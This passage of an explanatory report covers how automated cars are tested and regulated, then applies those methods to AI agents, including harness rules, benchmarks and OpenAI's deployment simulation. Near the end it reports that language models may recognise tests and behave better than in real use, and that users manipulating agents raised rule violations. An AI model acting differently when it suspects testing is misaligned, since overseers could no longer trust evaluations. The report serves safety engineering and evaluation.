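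|---|---|---|
| The control rule leaves enough room to stop | Speed, delays and braking | How the road looks |
| The detector finds stopped vehicles in low sun | Camera images | Braking |
| The new software stops the car sooner than the old | The difference between the two versions | Errors that affect both versions equally |
| The car crashes less often than human drivers | All of the above, and how often each situation occurs | Very little |

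A simulator used to find faults can be cruder than one used to support a claim of safety. If a search finds a crash, engineers can check on a track whether the real car does the same, so a false alarm wastes some of their time. They can't recheck millions of simulated tests that the car passed. For the same reason, a test can be useful even when parts of the environment are idealised. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, allows idealised perception in its virtual-testing procedure. Results obtained with idealised perception can't show that a car's real sensors would have detected the obstacle.

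More detail doesn't always bring a simulator closer to reality, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the real braking car detects a vehicle at 40 m and stops with 5 m to spare. A simulator puts the detection at 37 m, which is too late, and the braking at 9 m/s², which is too strong. The simulated car stops with

37 − 10 − 20² / (2 × 9) ≈ 4.8 m

to spare, which is nearly right. If engineers correct only the brakes, the gap becomes 37 − 10 − 25 = 2 m, so a better brake model has made the result worse. The original simulator was right by accident, however, and at another speed its two errors would no longer cancel so neatly.

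If fidelity is tied to a claim, developers could choose a claim that avoids the simulator's known weaknesses. They can guard against this by fixing the claim, the tolerance and the matched scenarios before they see the results. Even then, someone has to judge whether the evidence is enough. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) argues that credibility can't be produced objectively, because it consists of people's trust in the results, but that reasoning about a simulation's validity can support it. The paper suggests using design contracts for this. For example, a brake model could come with a written statement of the speeds and road surfaces for which it is valid.

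Neural networks pose a harder problem, because engineers may not know which properties the result depends on. The end-to-end system failed every real run in the second room, although engineers could reasonably have assumed that a room's background doesn't matter to a car that follows lane markings. Engineers can look for such dependencies by changing one feature of the simulated images at a time, such as the background or the colour of the floor, and seeing whether the car drives differently. They then need real tests to check that the network responds the same way to real backgrounds and floors, and they can still miss any feature they didn't think to change.

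## What evidence do regulators accept, and what is learned after release?

Regulators of automated driving increasingly ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. No single kind of test is enough for them, because simulators can be wrong, track tests are few, and a clean driving record may come from an older version of the software. A safety case has to explain why the combined evidence supports the claim. Some faults will still get through, so the newest rules also require companies to keep monitoring their cars on the road.

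### A small safety case

Suppose the maker of the braking car claims that it stops short of a stationary vehicle on dry roads, in daylight, at up to 20 m/s. The maker divides this into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In simulation, the detector reports the vehicle at least 40 m away | 3,000 simulated approaches without a late report |
| The simulated distance is at most 3 m too long | 19 matched runs in the simulator and on a track |
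| The car needs no more than 29 m to stop after a report | Bench tests of the 0.2 s delay, track tests of the brakes |
| The system switches itself off outside the stated conditions | Tests on ice, in the dark and at higher speeds |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims. If the detector reports the vehicle at 40 m in simulation, it should report it at 37 m or more in reality, and the car then stops with at least 37 − 29 = 8 m to spare.

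Writing the argument down makes it easier to see that its weak point is the simulator's accuracy. Inside the simulator, the chance of a late report is below about 1 in 1,000, based on 3,000 approaches. But with 19 matched runs, there is still up to a 1 in 20 chance that the next simulated distance is wrong by more than 3 m. An assessor would therefore ask for more matched runs before more simulation, and might also ask whether any of the track tests used a dirty windscreen.

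The company that wants to sell the car usually writes the safety case, and it may look mainly for evidence in its own favour. The safety case is therefore worth little unless someone independent tries to find flaws in it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

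Two standards offer guidance on what to include in a safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but can't detect a white lorry against a bright sky. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, then improve the system or restrict its use. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address but sets no pass mark. Under UL 4600, the safety case should also include an argument about situations that nobody has listed. A company can't test those situations, but it can track how often its cars meet something new. If new situations keep appearing at a steady rate, the list of known hazards is far from complete. UL 4600 also says that companies should keep collecting these measurements after release and revisit the safety case when an assumption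 proves false.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, after about ten years of work. The two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, have matching technical requirements. Both cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including those that may ask a human to take over. They don't cover driver assistance.

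The forum needed two instruments because countries approve cars in different ways. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. In most of these countries an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and the other members recognise that approval. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, Canada and China, and it serves as a common standard for national rules.

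According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafters rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". In practice, a manufacturer has four main duties.

The company must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, testing changes and deciding on a release, and auditors must check it. The audit matters because test results apply to only one version of the software, while sound procedures should also catch problems in the next. Sandhu and colleagues add that the rules assume the software won't keep learning in the vehicle and change how it drives, which would make the evidence out of date almost at once.

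The manufacturer must also support its safety case with virtual tests, closed-track tests and tests on real roads. Its test tools must be credible, and a scheme like ISO/PAS 34506 can help with this. A late change recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For the braking car, the manufacturer might have to state that nobody has compared the simulator with tests on ice.

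Assessors can then run their own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they can choose these tests starting from the operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. An assessor who doubts the braking car's detector could ask for approaches at 20 m/s at dusk, the limit of what the maker has promised.

The fourth duty begins after release. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Critical events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, and driving outside the operational design domain.

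The overall standard is a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than the average driver in most crash statistics, but nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept and calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it, without presuming any approach to be better than another. With this flexibility, two companies could meet the same requirement with different levels of safety, depending largely on how demanding the assessors are.

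The European Union already had rules of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) provides for a certificate for the safety management system and an assessment of the safety concept. It also lists test scenarios, such as lane keeping and lane changing, some to be run on a track and some on the road. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system soon.

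### When they take effect

Regulation 185 is not yet in force but will probably take effect on about 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. A UN official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also expected January 2027, whereas UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives "roughly one month" from the June vote.

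The parties established the global technical regulation in the treaty's Global Registry on 24 June 2026, according to the forum's session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained. The regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law.

The guidance meant to help authorities apply both instruments in the same way will come later still. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as its possible adoption date, so the first approvals under Regulation 185 could come before the official guidance.

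### The United States and China

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, voted on a text built around safety cases, but for the US it plans something closer to a driving test. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The agency is also proposing to drop requirements written for human drivers, such as a brake pedal in cars that nobody will drive, and wants to renew its incident-reporting rules with a lighter burden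 on companies.

Fixed tests are easier to enforce than an argument, and every company faces the same ones. But they can only cover situations the regulator has thought of, and developers can tune a car to pass them.

China's mandatory standard for self-driving cars takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), an automated system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. Cars that may hand control back to a person must monitor whether that person can take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must carry out a "minimum-risk maneuver", such as slowing down and stopping. In January, China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules drew on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

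### Waymo and stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other traffic generally has to wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and went past the extended stop arm. After a media report, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, documented in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

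NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

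Neither part was obviously wrong by itself. Making way for a bus is usually right, and the older feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the change. The fault appeared when a new version of one part altered the inputs of another. Waymo's report doesn't describe the tests that the August release passed, but they evidently didn't catch the combination. A test could miss it by ending as soon as the car had stopped for the bus. To catch it, the test would have to continue until the stop arm folded back and fail any car that moved before then.

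Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company sent a correction between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

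The problem continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

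Unlike the failure in the recall, this one came from a person's wrong decision after the car had stopped correctly. If only the car's software is under test, a remote assistant is part of the environment, and a simulation in which the assistant always answers correctly would miss this failure. The safety case for the service has to include the assistants, the images they see and how quickly they have to answer.

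On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School officials had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

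The inquiry is still open, and the evidence doesn't yet show how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, and the period since then has been much longer. So most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if it made them much rarer. NHTSA has kept the total count confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rates. Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but it includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and citations cover only the violations that someone noticed and ticketed.

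### Limiting the harm from the next fault

Companies can limit the harm from faults like this one by releasing new software in stages. They put it on a few cars first, watch those cars, and extend the release if nothing goes wrong. The school-bus fault shows how little a short first stage can reveal. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, which is one per 1.2 million miles. If a tenth of the fleet had run the release for a week, it would have covered 200,000 miles, and the chance of even one citation would have been

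1 − e^(−200,000/1,200,000) ≈ 15%

That tenth of the fleet would have had to drive for 18 weeks to reach a 95% chance. Monitoring that also catches violations nobody ticketed would shorten the wait. Waymo's field monitoring found one on 22 September, three days before the first citation.

In shadow operation, the new software runs in the car and receives live sensor data, but its commands go to a log instead of the brakes and steering, while the old software or a human drives. Engineers then review the moments when the new software's commands differ from what the driver or old software did. If the August release had run in shadow beside the previous version, the log could have contained a command to drive off while the real car was still waiting for the bus. An engineer would have had to find that entry among many harmless differences.

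Shadow operation puts nobody at additional risk, but it is an open-loop test, so the log can't show whether the new software would have recovered from its first mistake or how other drivers would have reacted.

A run-time monitor works while the car is in service. It is a small, simple program that checks a complicated one and takes over when a safety limit is about to be broken. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known version of this arrangement, called Simplex. For the braking car, the monitor could take the distance to the next object from a separate radar and order full braking when

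distance ≤ speed × 0.2 + speed² / (2 × 8) + 2

At 20 m/s this is 4 + 25 + 2 = 31 m. Engineers can verify this one line, even though the main driving software may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. If the radar is accurate and the brakes work as assumed, the car stops about 2 m short of a stationary object whatever the network does.

The monitor can work only as well as its sensor and fallback allow. Full braking is dangerous when the radar reports a harmless metal sign and a lorry is close behind. Stopping can also be the wrong fallback, for instance on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. Morrison complained in July that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews, who don't bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off". Waymo's feature for priority vehicles was meant to prevent this. In Austin, though, the safe fallback was to stay stopped, and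 the car had already stopped. A monitor could have kept it there until both the car's cameras and the assistant indicated that the bus had switched off its signals.

When no quick fix exists, a company can shrink the operational design domain. Waymo restricted freeway driving earlier in 2026 because its cars might enter closed construction zones, as NHTSA noted in a recall letter. The restriction evidently didn't last. In November California ordered Waymo off its freeways because of an "imminent hazard", and the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

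### Is the public part of the experiment?

Magnus Eriksson (2026), a researcher at Lund University, argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that European regulators have made the public subjects of "a continuously extended laboratory". Eriksson examined EU Regulation 2022/1426 and found three changes from older vehicle rules. Operational design domains limit where automated cars may drive, scenario tests judge the behaviour of the whole system rather than its components, and road tests and monitoring after sale remove the line between testing and use. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainties, and that regulators and companies instead keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on the road.

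The UN rules take the same approach and are designed around the fact that learning continues after release. The people behind them say that monitoring adds to the evidence required beforehand, since a manufacturer must first show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Richard Damm, who chairs the responsible UN working party, said in June, "This regulation is not a compromise on safety". The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

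Eriksson is right about the uncertainty, and no practical amount of testing before release could remove it. If regulators waited until it was gone, they would never approve the cars. If the cars crash less often than people do, that would lead to crashes that could have been avoided.

That doesn't settle whether the experiment is fair to the people in it. A patient in a drug trial can read about the risks and decline to take part, but a child getting off a school bus can't. Drug trials also usually have rules for stopping early and an independent board that sees all the data. In the school bus case, Waymo itself decided to keep operating near schools when local authorities asked it to stop, and the public still can't see the full count of incidents. Much of what is known came from outside the company, including the report from Atlanta and the recordings from cameras on Austin's buses.

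## Which of these methods carry over to AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. Engineers can use nearly all the methods described so far on an agent that handles refunds for an online shop, because it has a narrow job and few tools. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, for example, the agent looks up the order, refunds the $40 and writes back. The methods work much less well on an agent that does whatever its user asks.

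### Tools as sensors and actuators

The refund agent works in a loop that resembles the braking car's:

| Part of the loop | Braking car | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Camera and radar | Results of order searches, customers' messages |
| Software that decides | Detector and control software | The AI model and the program that runs it |
| Actuators | Brakes | Calls that pay a refund or send a message |
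| What the software controls | The car's motion | Order records and payments |
| The rest of the environment | Road, weather, other drivers | Customers, staff, the bank |

*ComplexMCP* (2026) formalizes the loop as a series of steps in which the model receives an observation, such as a message or a tool's output, and combines it with its internal state to choose an action. Later observations may depend on that action, so a realistic test has to be closed-loop.

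*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the model alone as open-loop. The feedback comes from the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls and determines what input the model gets next. The system under test therefore has to include the harness, and a model's good score in one harness is weak evidence of how well it will perform in another.

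An open-loop test of the refund agent might use recorded chats and check whether the agent's next step matches what a human employee did. It would miss a fault in which the payment system pays $40 but takes so long to confirm it that the harness reports a timeout, so the agent tries again and the customer receives $80. The payment and the timeout both worked, and trying again after an error is usually sensible. The fault appears only when the agent's own call has changed the account.

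Some agents are themselves part of a cyber-physical system. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, connected language-model agents to factory equipment through a digital twin, a software counterpart that relays data from the machines and commands back to them. The agents depended on precise digital models, and people still had to step in where safety was at stake. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls for closed-loop tests to replace evaluations that are still open-loop and confined to simulation.

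### An operational design domain for refunds

The shop could define the agent's operational design domain as requests in English about card payments of up to $50 for orders delivered in the last 30 days. An employee would handle all other requests.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending operational design domains from cars to AI systems in general. Road types and weather mean nothing for most of these systems, so Khlaaf replaced them with five categories:

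| Category | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Application | Customer service in an online shop |
| Users and other people involved | Customers, employees who approve large refunds |
| Vector (where a harm can enter or spread) | Customers' messages, the order database, the payment system |
| Protected characteristics | Whether the agent refuses people with poor English more often |
| Assets | The shop's money, customers' data |

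Assessors ask what could go wrong in each combination. Khlaaf gives three worked examples, including a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin, but does not test whether assessors find more hazards this way. The proposal's main value is its argument that a safety assessment must specify what the system will be used for. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design rather than a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

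Researchers who measure agents' abilities have the same problem. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes two studies of "household agents" that used "generalising" in quite different senses. The survey recommends placing every such claim in a hierarchy of domains and tasks, so that a result about moving objects indoors isn't mistaken for one about navigating a house.

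### Looking for hazards

STPA, the hazard analysis that asks how each command could be unsafe, needs little change for the command "pay a refund":

| How the command can be unsafe | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| It does not come | A customer with a broken kettle never gets the money |
| It comes when it should not | Someone claims a refund for another person's order |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before it has checked the order |
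| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent pays twice after a timeout |

The last row is a loose fit, because a refund has no duration and the number of payments has to take its place.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, described a similar example, in which an agent that resolves calendar conflicts can list events, change them and send emails. In their scenario, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Each tool works as intended, but their combined use discloses the user's private medical information.

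The researchers listed the people affected, what each values, how they could lose it, and what the agent would have to do to cause the loss. They then required that no email contain information private to someone other than the recipient, and that the agent email each participant once after every change. They described the tools and these two rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules.

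This proof covers only short sequences in a model of the tools and did not involve a working agent. The rules also depend on correct labels, since a program can't keep an appointment private unless it is marked as private.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent in an imaginary AI company modelled on real companies' public documents. One of the unsafe commands is a shutdown order that comes after the harm is done, because monitoring reviews a session only after it ends or because approval takes too long. Tests of the AI model alone would not reveal this problem. The researchers could use STPA in its standard form, but without a company's internal data they could not confirm that any of the hazards occur.

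*RL-STPA* (2026) is more cautious and argues that analysts must reinterpret STPA's steps for software that learned its behaviour by trial and error. The two papers may not disagree much. Analysts can list an agent's unsafe commands without looking inside the model, but it is harder to explain why a neural network would give such a command. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and derived 29 principles for the tool, each tied to a check in its code.

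### From a hazard to a rule

One hazard in the table leads to the requirement "no refund before the order is checked". A program can test it on the agent's log. For every order k:

refund of k at step t ⇒ successful check of k at some earlier step s < t

Testers can use the rule as an oracle after a test run. The harness can also apply it during use and refuse any refund that breaks it, making the rule a run-time monitor like the braking car's simple radar check. An agent that never pays anyone would still satisfy the rule, so the shop also needs to require that valid claims get paid.

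Few tests of AI agents state clear rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 agent security and safety benchmarks. Forty-nine stated no requirements, and 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word. Only seven had requirements that someone could verify.

The researchers then studied 126 requirements for three agents, which handled airline bookings, a car's voice controls and medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Code could not enforce requirements about tone, invented facts or common sense. Under one such rule, the airline agent could offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asked for it, and somebody has to interpret what counts as asking.

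Hong and colleagues first ran the checks without blocking anything, to measure how often agents broke the enforceable rules. On 50 airline tasks, an agent using GPT-5 broke at least one rule in 20% of tasks, and one using the older GPT-4o did so in 52%, even though both agents' instructions included the rules. With blocking switched on, violations fell to zero by construction. The share of tasks completed rose from 68% to 70% with GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o. Neither change was statistically significant, so there is no sign here that blocking makes agents less useful, though 50 tasks could reveal only a large effect. Newer models may break fewer rules, but blocking prevents violations of the enforceable rules however often a model attempts them.

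Engineers can verify the checks around a model and leave the model itself unverified. Of the methods that carry over to AI agents, this one has the best support. Khlaaf warns that formal verification and exhaustive testing don't carry over to machine-learning models, because the design determines how a model learns and not what it learns. That warning is about the model, so it doesn't conflict with verifying the checks.

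### Structural testing

In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) adapted ordinary component and integration tests to agents at BMW and Amazon Web Services. They log every call to the model and its tools (a trace), check conditions automatically (assertions), and use stand-ins that return prewritten answers (mocks). Developers run many quick tests of single parts, fewer tests of how the parts interact, and the fewest tests of the whole agent.

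One of their agents helps drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up the customer and then saved the right number. The wording of the reply doesn't matter, so developers can repeat the test in German or Chinese by translating one message. In another test, a mock supplies the agent's side of the opening conversation, and the real model then has to book an appointment for winter tyres. A second agent diagnoses faults in cloud services. Its developers check that it reads the system's architecture before the error logs, because different services produce similar errors. This is an ordering requirement, like "no refund before the order is checked".

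The developers reported that they found the causes of failures faster and could run tests automatically after every change. Kohl and colleagues did not compare teams with and without the method, and they acknowledge that this evidence is only qualitative.

A mocked model also limits what a test can establish. If the mock orders a refund too early and the harness refuses it, the test shows that the harness works, but not how often the real model would try. Code coverage has a similar limit. The driver assistant's tests covered 96% of its program code, measured in lines and branches, but nobody has a comparable count of the situations a language model might face.

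### From mocked tools to real customers

The shop can bring in the environment in stages, much as carmakers do:

| Stage | Tools | Customers | Fault it can first reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked tools | Prewritten answers | Prewritten messages | The agent pays before checking the order |
| Sandbox | A working copy of the shop's software, with no real money | Simulated | The agent pays twice after a timeout |
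| Shadow operation | Real searches, but refunds go only to a log | Real, served by employees | Kinds of request that nobody listed |
| Limited live use | Real, with caps | A small share of real customers | Customers who change their story after a refusal |

Simulated tools make it easy to inject faults. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) has a language model write ordinary scenarios from an agent's instructions and tools, then creates harder variants by changing what the tools return. For the refund agent, for example, an order search could return another customer's order. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generated 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools, 67 for each of 16 kinds of risk. Its conversations last at most four turns, so they can't reveal faults that develop only over a longer exchange.

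In shadow operation, the shop compares the agent's logged decisions with those of its employees. As with a car, the log can't show what would have happened if the agent's decisions had been carried out, such as how a customer would have argued back after a refusal.

For limited live use, the shop might allow 100 refunds a day of at most $50 each, which limits the agent's payouts to $5,000 a day. If the agent makes 3,000 refunds, which takes 30 days at the full daily limit, and none is wrongful, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of wrongful refunds below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Someone has to check all 3,000, because a wrongful refund isn't obvious the way a crash is.

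### Where agents are easier to test

Engineers can often copy a software environment exactly. A sandbox can run the same order database and payment code as the real shop, so it need not differ from the shop in the way simulated brakes differ from real ones. Engineers can also reset the copy after each run and run many copies at once. If a conversation takes three minutes, 3,000 conversations take 150 hours one after another, but nine minutes on 1,000 copies.

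Testers of AI agents can even stop a run in the middle and try something else, whereas the testers of ACAS X had to replay each encounter from the beginning. Some of the checks Hong and colleagues wrote needed information that the agent's normal tool call left out, such as the customer's identity. For these, they paused the agent, returned to the moment before the call, asked the model to repeat the call with the missing detail, and then resumed the original run unchanged.

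Money limits testing more than time does. One run of a benchmark with 50 to 300 tasks cost Hong and colleagues about $80. Runs must be repeated because, as *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes, an agent may take a different path each time. The shop also can't copy everything into the sandbox. The customers there are simulated, and how well they imitate real ones is a separate question.

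### Where the comparison fails

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases from aviation or nuclear power don't fit modern AI. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and they often have no agreed right answers to test it against. A supplier may also change the model without telling the company that uses it. The paper therefore keeps the basic idea of a safety case but replaces the traditional form with new templates for AI.

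A general-purpose agent with a web browser, email and a credit card lacks the natural bounds of a car, which stays on the ground, or a refund agent, whose tools confine it to refunds. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents that Hong and colleagues found had verifiable rules that applied across tasks, compared with five of the 25 for specialised agents. Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately, and Doshi and colleagues would build narrow agents instead. That works for the shop that runs a refund agent, but a company that sells a general-purpose agent can't assess every use its customers will think of, so the doubters are right on this point.

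**Some rules for agents don't give a smooth score.** Falsification gets a useful robustness value from "No refund above $50", since a refund of $49 is closer to a violation than one of $10, but "No refund before the order is checked" gives only a pass or a fail. Testers can partly get around this by repeating each conversation and using the failure rate as the score. If one wording leads to an early refund in three of 20 runs and another in none, the search can continue from the first. This takes 20 times as many runs and doesn't help when failures are so rare that every wording scores zero. The flat scores in the gearbox benchmark were a milder version of this problem.

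**No physical law limits how much an AI agent can change in one step.** A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a tenth of a second, so engineers can calculate everywhere it might be by then. An agent can erase an order or email every customer with one tool call. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes tool calls in a mathematical model of feedback control, but leaves more complete guarantees of stability to future work. Engineers can instead build limits into the tools, such as the $5,000 daily cap. The cap holds whatever the model does, provided it covers every route, but an agent that can also issue gift vouchers could give away far more if the cap doesn't include them.

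Without physical continuity, each test of an agent is also less informative. A car that stops safely from 19 m/s and from 21 m/s will almost certainly stop safely from 20, whereas an agent may grant a refund to one customer and refuse it to another who describes the same broken kettle in different words. Cars driven by neural networks share this weakness to some extent. The small car, for example, failed in a room with a different background.

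**People adapt.** Most drivers try to avoid a crash, but a dishonest customer gains when the refund agent fails. If one customer finds a story that always works and posts it online, a wrongful-refund rate of 1 in 1,000 can rise within a day, and the earlier clean record is no longer evidence about the new mix of requests. Testers can treat the environment as an opponent, as adaptive stress testing does. When Hong and colleagues did this with the medical-records agent, violations occurred in 62% of tasks where users tried to manipulate it, compared with 23% of ordinary tasks. Blocking stopped all of these violations, but a rule in code can't be used to check whether the kettle was really broken.

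Customers may also send agents of their own. *The CASE Framework* (2026) finds that existing work on agents as control systems analyses one agent's loop at a time and does not explain what happens when such agents interact.

**Models change often.** Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can make existing safeguards out of date overnight, because the company tuned its monitoring to the old one. Carmakers face the same problem with software updates, and they also have to repeat their tests. The shop can rerun its sandbox tests in minutes, and the rules in the harness remain valid, but the live record has to start again. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the agent will barely complete its 3,000 refunds before they no longer count as evidence about the current model.

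**The system may recognise a test.** A language model may notice that its customers are simulated and behave better than it would with real ones. Cars can do this too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose and investigators could look for it in the code, whereas a model may pick up the behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal it. One method that Carlucci and colleagues used looks for accidents that arise from ordinary variation in people's work, and it explicitly assumes that nothing in the system is trying to evade the controls.

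Shadow operation is a partial answer, because the requests are real and contain none of the clues a simulator would leave. The agent could still detect that its refunds never reach the customer, for instance if a later search shows the order as unpaid. The rules in the harness block an early refund whether or not the agent recognises a test. For anything the rules don't cover, the shop needs to know how often models recognise tests and how much their behaviour then changes.

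## What have tests of AI agents in realistic environments shown?

Researchers have begun to check tests of AI agents against what happens with real people and systems. Replaying real conversations helps forecast how often a new model will misbehave, but the forecasts vary in accuracy. Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, and simulated tools often fail to reflect changes an agent has made. Models can also distinguish most conventional tests from real use.

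### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests a new model on conversations that people have already had with its predecessor, and calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
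3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of known ones.
5. Have another model grade every reply for each kind on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
6. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers froze their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, but after the model's release, because they had improved the method in the meantime. They applied the method to the earlier models retrospectively.

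Developers deciding on a release want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the standard test 7 times. Three of the standard test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't predict any change. Only four of the 13 cases were forecasts, all for GPT-5.4, and deployment simulation got all four right. The other nine were retrospective.

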